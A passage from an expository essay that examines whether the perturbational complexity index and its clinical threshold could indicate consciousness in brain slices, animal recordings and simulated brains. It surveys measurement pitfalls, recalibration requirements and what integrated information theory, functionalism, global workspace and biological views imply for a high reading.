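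One group has computed a version of PCI-ST on simulated brains, and the values were much higher than those recorded from people. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* describes whole-brain models of individual people, in which the modellers stimulated one of 90 nodes at a time. The simulated values averaged 130 for healthy controls, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive patients, while awake people averaged about 48 in Comolatti's recordings. Any cut-off taken from those recordings would class nearly all the models as conscious, including most of the models of unresponsive patients.

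The order of the three groups is right, but they overlap heavily. The standard deviations are between 22 and 28, while the highest and lowest averages differ by 14. A value picked at random from the controls would be higher than one picked at random from the unresponsive patients only about two times in three.

#### Rats and mice

In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), Arena, Comolatti and colleagues adapted PCI to living rats. They screwed 16 recording electrodes through the skull to touch the membrane around the brain, and sent a one-millisecond electrical pulse into the motor cortex every ten seconds. Each rat was tested awake and then anaesthetised, so it served as its own control. The response was complex in waking and far simpler under propofol and sevoflurane.

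Rats can't report what they experience, so the researchers relied on reflexes. They chose doses at which rats no longer righted themselves when laid on their backs, then raised the dose until the rats didn't react to a tail pinch. These tests support calling the rats unresponsive. Inferring that they were also unconscious seems reasonable mainly because the same drugs remove experience in people.

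Ketamine again differed from the other drugs. Signs that had changed together under propofol and sevoflurane, such as the loss of fast activity and of phase-locking, did not change together under ketamine, and the results depended on the strength and site of the stimulus. In Casali's healthy volunteers, neither strength nor site significantly affected PCI. A threshold that does not depend on the stimulus in people may therefore depend on it in a smaller brain or in a model.

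*Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* found that the response also depended on the depth of the stimulus. In awake mice, a pulse into the deep layers of the cortex set off a brief burst of firing, about 120 milliseconds of silence and then a rebound. It also produced a late EEG wave at around 180 milliseconds, which the researchers attribute to a loop between cortex and thalamus. A pulse into the upper layers did not produce this wave.

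A modeller who stimulates the wrong layer of a simulated circuit may get a simple response even if the circuit is capable of a complex one. A simulated patch without a thalamus also lacks the loop that seems to produce much of the late response in a living brain, so there is little reason to expect it to reach the complexity values measured in whole animals.

The late wave also shrank when the mice ran, though running mice are presumably no less conscious than still ones. The response can therefore become simpler for reasons unrelated to consciousness, at least in mice.

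### The threshold applied literally

Here are the human ranges beside the published values for slices and simulations that use the original index:

| System | Signal | PCI | Verdict at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, awake | Estimated cortical currents | 0.44–0.67 | Conscious |
| People, deep sleep or anaesthesia (not ketamine) | Estimated cortical currents | 0.12–0.31 | Unconscious |
| Ferret slices, slow oscillation | Firing near electrodes | 0.10 | Unconscious |
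| Ferret slices, wake-like | Firing near electrodes | 0.14–0.18 | Unconscious |
| Simulated patch, slow oscillation | Simulated synaptic currents | 0.08 | Unconscious |
| Simulated patch, wake-like | Simulated synaptic currents | 0.14 | Unconscious |
| Whole-brain model, default settings | Voltage of each node | 0.39 | Conscious |
| Whole-brain model, tuned | Voltage of each node | 0.54 | Conscious |

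The average values for slices and patches all fall on the unconscious side of the threshold, and the wake-like slices score lower than the average person in deep sleep. Most people would accept that a slice is unconscious, but this result isn't evidence that the threshold works for slices, because it would classify the tissue as unconscious in any state. It therefore couldn't warn anyone if the tissue became conscious.

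The default whole-brain model errs in the other direction. Its rhythm is uniform and its response is brief and local, yet it scores the same as the average minimally conscious patient or a volunteer lightly sedated with propofol.

Applying the 0.31 threshold to the simulation PCI ratio would make even less sense, because a model that did not respond to the pulse at all would score 1 and be classified as conscious.

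### Changing the number without changing the circuit

PCI values differ between systems partly because the systems differ and partly because the measurements do. Estimating how large the measurement effect can be is useful because a builder can reduce it.

Clinicians estimate roughly 3,000 cortical currents, each a weighted mixture of the same 60 electrode signals. Many rows of the grid therefore resemble one another, and the grid compresses more easily than its size suggests. Gaglioti and colleagues instead used the voltage of each of their model's 998 nodes directly.

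Suppose source estimation had turned each row of their grid into three identical rows, for a total of about 3,000. If the copies sit side by side, the chunk count hardly changes, but the number of entries L triples. The default model's PCI would fall from 0.39 to about 0.14, and the tuned model's from 0.54 to about 0.19. Both would drop below the threshold of 0.31, although nothing in the models had changed. Estimated currents are not exact copies, so the real effect would be smaller, but a much smaller effect would still be enough to take the default model below the threshold.

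Slice recordings have fewer channels than human ones, so they give much smaller grids. This should inflate their PCI, yet slices score low. Correcting for grid size would lower their scores further, so grid size cannot explain why slices score lower than people. The more likely reasons are that the 16 recording sites cover a small piece of tissue and that the tissue has lost its connections to the rest of the brain.

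Clinical PCI covers the 300 milliseconds after the pulse, while D'Andola's group recorded slices for two seconds. If an awake volunteer's response filled a fifth of the grid and ended within the clinical window, recording for two seconds would lower PCI by about 36 per cent, because the extra time would dilute the score just as a silent, unconnected patch does. A volunteer at the bottom of the waking range would drop from 0.44 to 0.28, which is below the threshold, and so would be classed as unconscious while fully awake.

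Researchers use different normalisation formulas and also disagree on how unlikely an entry must be by chance before it counts as a response. Gaglioti and colleagues set the threshold so that the largest value arising by chance across all nodes exceeds it only 5 per cent of the time. This is much stricter than allowing each entry a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, which can put many false 1s in the grid. An article that reports only "p < 0.05" doesn't specify which criterion was used.

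The clinical cut-off applies to the highest value across several stimulation sites, but the values of 0.39 and 0.54 each come from a single site. Testing sites across the whole model could raise these values but not lower them, so the default model could look even more conscious under the clinical rule.

### What a recalibration would need

A modeller could remove most of these differences by copying the full clinical procedure. The program would use around 200 pulses and the same few stimulation sites, then calculate the voltages at 60 scalp electrodes with a realistic amount of noise. It would analyse those voltages with the same source estimation and 300-millisecond window that clinics use for real recordings. This is feasible for whole-brain models, several of which already produce simulated EEG.

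The next step would be to test the procedure on people for whom the answer is known. A modeller could fit a model to each ketamine volunteer's resting recordings and check whether its PCI falls on the correct side of 0.31, both in waking and under the drug. Ketamine would be the harder state to model, since Sacha's simulation, for one, cannot reproduce the difference between ketamine and xenon.

Gaglioti and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which modellers tune a model to a plausible regime, calibrate it against a particular person's data, and then validate it against independent recordings. They regard their own work as the tuning stage.

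If a test makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Casali's 24 unconscious volunteers all fell on the correct side of the threshold, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent. Showing that the false-alarm rate in simulations is no higher than 5 per cent would take about 60 simulated unconscious states without a mistake. Each would have to come from a different person, because runs of one model with different random noise are not independent cases.

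If all of this succeeded, the threshold would indicate whether the volunteer would be conscious if their brain were in this state. That would be valuable in medicine, because a doctor could test a model of a patient instead of the patient. It would not show whether the model itself is conscious, because the threshold was calibrated only on people. Whether the threshold also applies to a simulation depends on whether a simulation can be conscious at all, which is a theoretical question.

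Fitting a cut-off to labelled simulated states doesn't solve the problem. Modellers call a simulated brain "awake" because its activity resembles a waking EEG, so the cut-off would detect that resemblance, which they could measure without PCI.

Recalibrating the threshold is harder still for simulated fragments of a brain. A whole-brain model can be compared with a person who can wake up and report, but a model of a cortical column can only be compared with a slice of cortex, from which no one has ever obtained a report. An emulation's builders would simulate fragments first, so a recalibration on whole-brain models would come too late for the stage at which they most want a warning.

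### Comparing states within one set-up

Ranking states is much less demanding than classifying them. If the same circuit is measured with the same electrodes, window and formula in every state, most of the distortions above affect all its scores in roughly the same way. In the example with tripled rows, the tuned model still scores higher than the default model after both fall below 0.31.

The experiments support this, with exceptions. Wake-like states score higher than sleep-like or anaesthetised ones in slices, in the simulated patch and in living rats and mice, even though the electrodes and scales in these studies are very different.

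The choice of time window can still distort a ranking. In people, waking and unconscious scores begin to differ only about 100 milliseconds after the pulse, and in a new kind of circuit nobody knows in advance when the difference will appear. Calculating PCI cumulatively, as Casali did, would show when the scores diverge.

Single readings are also unreliable, both in models fitted to patients and in brain slices, so model builders should compare many runs of each state and check how much the states' values overlap.

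Even a correct ranking by PCI does not show where the boundary between conscious and unconscious lies. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* includes recordings from eight mice under three levels of the anaesthetic isoflurane, in which PCI rose steadily as the anaesthesia became lighter. The mice were anaesthetised at all three levels, so the whole rise took place within what researchers ordinarily call one state. PCI could likewise rise in a simulation without any change in whether the simulation is conscious.

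## What theories of consciousness say about a high reading on a simulation

A simulated brain could score 0.55 on PCI, the average for a healthy, awake person, even when tested with an exact copy of the clinical procedure. Whether the simulation might be conscious would then depend on why PCI is high in awake people, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

### Marker and constituent

A marker is a sign that accompanies something, while a constituent is part of what the thing is. A temperature of 39 °C is a marker of infection in a person, but it doesn't indicate infection in a bath. Being H₂O is what makes something water, so it identifies water anywhere.

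Clinical researchers have validated PCI only as a marker. Everyone they tested had a living brain, a body and a history of learning, so their results cannot show whether a complex response would indicate consciousness in a simulation that lacks those things.

Integrated information theory (IIT) inspired PCI, but PCI does not test the theory's central claim that an experience is identical to a certain causal structure, wherever that structure occurs. Barrett and colleagues call the clinical results encouraging for IIT but equally compatible with a weaker version of the theory, which only looks for measures that accompany consciousness in particular circumstances.

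Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that a brain measure that reliably reveals consciousness in healthy adults does not help with infants, other animals or machines, which may lack the same mechanisms and still support experience in another way. Applying PCI to a simulation therefore requires a theory of consciousness.

### Integrated information theory judges the machine

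IIT gives a negative answer for ordinary computers. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Consciousness is the power of a physical system to affect itself as a single whole. It depends on what the system is and not on what it does, as Albantakis and Tononi (2021) put it in *What we are is more than what we do*.
2. A simulated neuron is not a physical part of anything. It is a set of numbers that a processor reads and rewrites. The physical parts are the computer's transistors.
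3. Physical parts form a conscious whole only if every way of cutting them apart destroys some of their causal power, and only if no overlapping set of parts is more integrated.
4. The circuits of a conventional computer do not form such a whole. They break down into many small groups, each with very little Φ.
5. The groups are the same whatever program is running, so simulating a waking brain makes no difference.

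Tononi and Koch (2015) compare consciousness to mass in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*. A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time around itself, and in their view simulating a brain does not make a computer any more conscious.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested the last two steps on two systems small enough to analyse. These were a network of four on-off units that feed back on one another and a basic computer of 117 units that reproduced the network's behaviour exactly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reports a Φ of 391.25 for the network and less than 6 for the computer. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the computer as a whole has no integrated information. Only parts of it do, such as the clock and the memory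 registers, and their causal structures would be the same if the computer simulated a different network.

PCI cannot detect this difference. Given the same starting state and random numbers, a program produces the same simulated spikes whether it is run on a laptop, on a supercomputer or by hand on paper. PCI is therefore the same in all three cases, although Φ, as IIT defines it, may differ greatly between them. A builder who accepts IIT should ignore the simulated score and examine the hardware.

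Flipping bits in the hardware, as *Beyond mimicry* proposes, might not help either. One flipped bit in a simulation's memory can eventually change most of what the program calculates, so the response could be widespread and complex even if the chip's Φ is low.

The verdict on computers is open to doubt. Barrett and colleagues' objection that Φ is undefined for real physical systems applies to computers as well as brains. The 117-unit machine is an idealised computer whose gates have no smaller parts. Tononi and Koch only "suspect" that a computer would break down in this way, and one reason they gave is that each gate in a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. Mayeux's ring shows that Φ can be high even with few inputs, so the arrangement of the gates must matter too.

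IIT allows for conscious machines. Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain. Neuromorphic hardware, in which each model neuron is a physical circuit, might meet that condition. The same emulation could then be conscious on one machine and not on another, even though its PCI would be identical on both.

### The unfolding argument

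Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue that no experiment could support a theory of this kind. Their target is every theory that ties consciousness to how the parts of a system interact, regardless of what the system does. The argument has four premises:

- Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
- For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that turns the same inputs into the same outputs.
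- Experiments that rely on outputs cannot distinguish two systems that always give the same outputs.
- Researchers cannot assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the two are related is what they want to find out.

Kanai and Ma (2026) describe a small network in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that shows how a network can be unfolded. It has two on-off units, x and y, and an on-off input. At each step, x takes the previous value of y, and y turns on if either the previous value of x or the input was on, but not both. Only x is visible from outside. If both units start off and the input is on, off, on, on, then the values of x, including its starting value, are off, off, on, off, off.

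The network contains a loop because x affects y and y affects x. To unfold it, an engineer builds a separate copy of x and y for every time step and wires each copy to the next. Signals in the unfolded network travel only forwards, and its outputs match the original's for as many steps as the engineer has built.

Under IIT, a network without feedback has zero Φ. If a person's brain were unfolded into such a network with the same input-output behavior, it would describe a sunset exactly as the person does but, according to IIT, experience nothing. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or untestable, since only someone who already accepts the theory has a reason to deny that the unfolded version is conscious.

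The unfolding argument also applies to PCI. Doerig and colleagues treat the magnetic pulse as another input. If the recorded activity counts as an output, an unfolded network could reproduce the whole response and so have the same PCI, even though its Φ is zero.

Tononi and Koch had already accepted the consequence, calling the unfolded system a "perfect zombie". They think researchers should test a theory first on themselves, then on other healthy people, then on monkeys that can give similar reports, and only afterwards extrapolate to cases such as newborn babies and computer simulations. On this view, the unfolded system is not a counterexample, because nobody knows that it is conscious.

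In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that this undermines IIT. If consciousness is independent of anything measurable, we cannot trust reports of experience, including those from which the theory derives its starting assumptions.

Much depends on the fourth premise. Researchers can tell a network from its unfolded copy by looking inside, but they disagree about whether the internal difference is evidence about consciousness. Doerig and colleagues accept measurements that reliably correlate with people's reports, as PCI does. But nobody can check whether that correlation holds for a simulated fragment that cannot report anything.

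### Computational functionalism: the simulated dynamics might be enough

Computational functionalism is the view that computational organisation determines consciousness. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish a version in which only the outputs for each input matter from one in which the method of computing them matters as well. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods. An emulation copies a brain's internal dynamics as well as its behaviour, so it is a strong candidate for consciousness under either version.

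A common objection to calling a simulated circuit conscious is that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Functionalists can answer that simulating some processes reproduces them, since a simulated calculator gives correct sums and a simulated chess player can beat a real opponent. The question is whether simulating consciousness reproduces it, as with arithmetic, or only models it, as with a storm.

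The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a simulation could be conscious by imagining that a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that do the same job. The person's behaviour and reports would never change, so it is hard to see how their experience could fade without their noticing. This argument is stronger for silicon neurons than for software, because a defender of integrated information theory (IIT) can accept replacing every neuron with a separate device and object only when one computer replaces all of the devices.

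#### What a simulation would have to preserve

Kanai and Ma try to specify when a simulation has the same organisation as a brain. They require its internal states to be real distinctions that affect what it does next, and to respond as the brain's states would when someone interferes with them. Matching outputs is not enough, and neither is an observer's interpretation, since an observer with a suitable code could match a rock's states to almost any computation.

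Their two-unit network shows what this rules out:

| Machine | Outputs match the original | Effect of holding y on |
|---|---|---|
| Two memory cells that the machine overwrites at every step | Always | Same as in the original |
| Unfolded chain of copies | Up to a fixed number of steps | Same only if someone holds every copy of y on |
| Table that lists the output for every input history | Always | None, because the table has no y |
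| Recording of one run | Only for the recorded input | None |

An ordinary simulation resembles the first machine because it stores each neuron's state and overwrites it at every step. Kanai and Ma still leave open whether a conventional computer meets their conditions. They prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same consciousness. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the conclusion.

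Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT about which units of a computer to use when calculating Φ. IIT starts from the hardware elements, but Kanai and Ma suspect that this is an outside observer's choice. The more natural units might be combinations of many elements, such as all the memory that represents one neuron. IIT also allows consciousness at only one level of detail in a system, which Kanai and Ma do not assume. If IIT is right on both points, the hardware's low Φ means that the simulation has little or no consciousness, even if the simulated circuit gives a high reading.

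#### What PCI would leave untested

For a functionalist, PCI is at least a better guide than the Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous activity, which would be high even for a recording of a waking brain played back on a screen. PCI measures the response to a pulse, and the recording would not respond to one.

But PCI tests little of what Kanai and Ma require, which is that the simulation match the brain under every relevant disturbance. It uses one kind of pulse at a few sites and reduces the result to a single number. A simulated brain rewired so that it no longer recognised faces or remembered anything might respond to a pulse with the same complexity. The tuned whole-brain model scored 0.54 even though a neural mass model may miss whatever individual neurons compute. Functionalists would want evidence that a simulation perceives, remembers and directs its attention, and complexity measures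 don't provide it.

### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning. Barrett and colleagues say the PCI results arguably fit this theory too, and cite a 2023 article by Farisco and Jean-Pierre Changeux. The fit makes sense because a broadcast needs long-range connections that can carry activity across the brain, and in deep sleep the response to a pulse stays local.

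A high PCI is still weak evidence of a global workspace. Global workspace theory also requires selection, in which many pieces of information compete and only a few are widely shared, and a magnetic pulse does not test for that. A broadcast could even lower PCI if it produced the same activity everywhere, because uniform activity is easy to compress.

Global workspace theory does not exclude conscious simulations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says that mechanisms for selecting and distributing information can apparently run on conventional systems. A high PCI in a simulated patch of visual cortex would mean little on this theory, because the patch has no speech, memory or planning systems to broadcast to. In a nearly complete emulation, it would be a reason to look for a workspace. Kanai and Ma mention a suitable test, which is to disrupt the suspected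 workspace and see whether the specialised systems lose access to the information.

IIT and global workspace theory also differ on quiet networks. Tononi and Koch predict that a cortex whose neurons are nearly all silent could still be conscious, provided the neurons are able to fire. Workspace theory ties consciousness to activity that spreads. PCI cannot be used to decide between them because the pulse makes the network active, so it measures what the network can do rather than what it was doing beforehand.

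### Biological views

Biological naturalism claims that consciousness needs a living substrate. Anil Seth defends the view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, starting from the fact that a brain has to keep a body alive. According to Chandaria and colleagues, he argues that the brain constantly estimates the body's internal state, such as its heart rate and blood sugar, and that feelings are these estimates as experienced from within. A simulated cortex has no body to keep alive, so on this view no PCI reading would be evidence that it feels anything.

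Another version concerns how brains compute. Chandaria and colleagues describe work by Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who point out that brain activity is continuous and tightly coupled across scales. A change in ion channels can alter activity across the brain, and activity across the brain can alter ion channels. Engineers design digital computers to keep such scales separate. Milinkovic and Aru accept that a non-biological system with the right properties could be conscious, but PCI does not test for those properties.

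At the other extreme, some biologists think that every living cell is sentient. If they are right, a ferret slice with a slice PCI of 0.10 has experiences, while a simulation that scores 0.55 may have none.

Kanai and Ma reply that defenders of biology should say what living material contributes, because the material is irrelevant if some other medium could do the same job. The demand is reasonable, but the lack of a good answer does not show that biology is irrelevant. Every subject in the clinical studies was alive, so we can't learn from them whether living material matters.

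### Simple systems with high readings

If a measure gives high readings to systems that almost nobody thinks are conscious, that is a reason to doubt that the property it measures is a constituent of consciousness. The best-known example for Φ comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objected in 2014 that IIT assigns huge values to simple grids of logic gates. Barrett and colleagues explain that when all the gates are inactive, Φ rises without limit as the grid grows.

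Tononi replied on Aaronson's blog with *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*. IIT associates a grid with the experience of empty space, a little like looking at a blank wall, so its defenders can accept that the grid has an experience. Barrett and colleagues add that a high Φ does not have to mean a rich experience. The grid's state never changes, so neither does its experience, which contains only space. They concede that attributing any consciousness to the grid may still seem counterintuitive.

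Mayeux's ring shows that a system can have an enormous Φ and a low PCI. Each of its 40 units takes input from three units and turns on when an odd number of them are on, so if all the units are on, they stay on forever. The ring has an enormous Φ in this state. If a pulse switches one unit off, algebra shows that the ring must return to the same state within 120 steps and then repeat itself. A record of 1,200 steps has 48,000 entries, but at most 4,800 of them come before the repetition begins, so the PCI is below 0.15, which would class the ring as unconscious under the clinical threshold.

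The opposite case is just as easy to build. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that all update together according to a fixed rule. A cell turns on if exactly one of two things holds: its left neighbour was on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was on. If every cell is off, the row stays off. Switch on a single cell and the pattern grows like this:

| Step | Cells, from the first that is on to the last |
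|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 |

The middle of the pattern soon looks random enough that programmers have used it to generate random numbers. But every repetition of the pulse gives exactly the same result, so averaging removes none of it. A large enough grid recorded from the middle would therefore have a PCI close to 1, higher than any awake person's.

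Doctors can reply that PCI is a marker for human brains and that nobody proposed it for cellular automata such as Rule 30. The reply works, but it would also rule out using PCI on simulated brains unless someone can say why they resemble real brains in the respects that matter.

Other theories have a similar problem with small systems. Albantakis notes that a few interacting neurons are often enough to implement the mechanism that a theory associates with consciousness. A theory that sets no minimum size may therefore have to attribute consciousness to a tiny circuit, whatever the circuit's PCI.

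### Extending tests beyond people

Albantakis thinks it can make sense to judge whether other animals are conscious from shared ancestry and similar abilities, without choosing a theory of consciousness. For artificial systems, she considers a theory essential. An emulation falls between the two cases because it copies the organisation of an evolved brain but is not related to it by descent.

*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) describes the approach of IIT's supporters, who validate the theory in people who can report their experiences and then judge animals and artefacts by their physical structure. This approach would ignore any reading on the simulated activity. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, instead assess AI systems against several neuroscientific theories. Someone building an emulation could assess it the same way, with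 PCI as one piece of evidence among many.

Chandaria and colleagues combine the theories into one estimate. They distinguish five levels of description, from outward behaviour to the relationship between an organism and its environment. For each level, the user estimates how likely it is to be the one that matters for consciousness and how likely the system is to be conscious if that level is what matters, then takes the weighted average. For current language models, the result ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions.

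As an invented example, a builder might give 40 per cent credence to computational functionalism and 60 per cent to views on which a simulation on ordinary hardware is not conscious, whatever its PCI. If a high PCI raised the chance of consciousness under functionalism from 5 to 20 per cent, the builder's overall estimate would rise from 2 to 8 per cent. With this division of credence, no PCI reading could raise the estimate above 40 per cent.

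An estimate of 8 per cent may still be worth acting on. Campero and colleagues argue that digital consciousness merits attention if someone still gives it some credence after weighing the objections, because the moral stakes are high.
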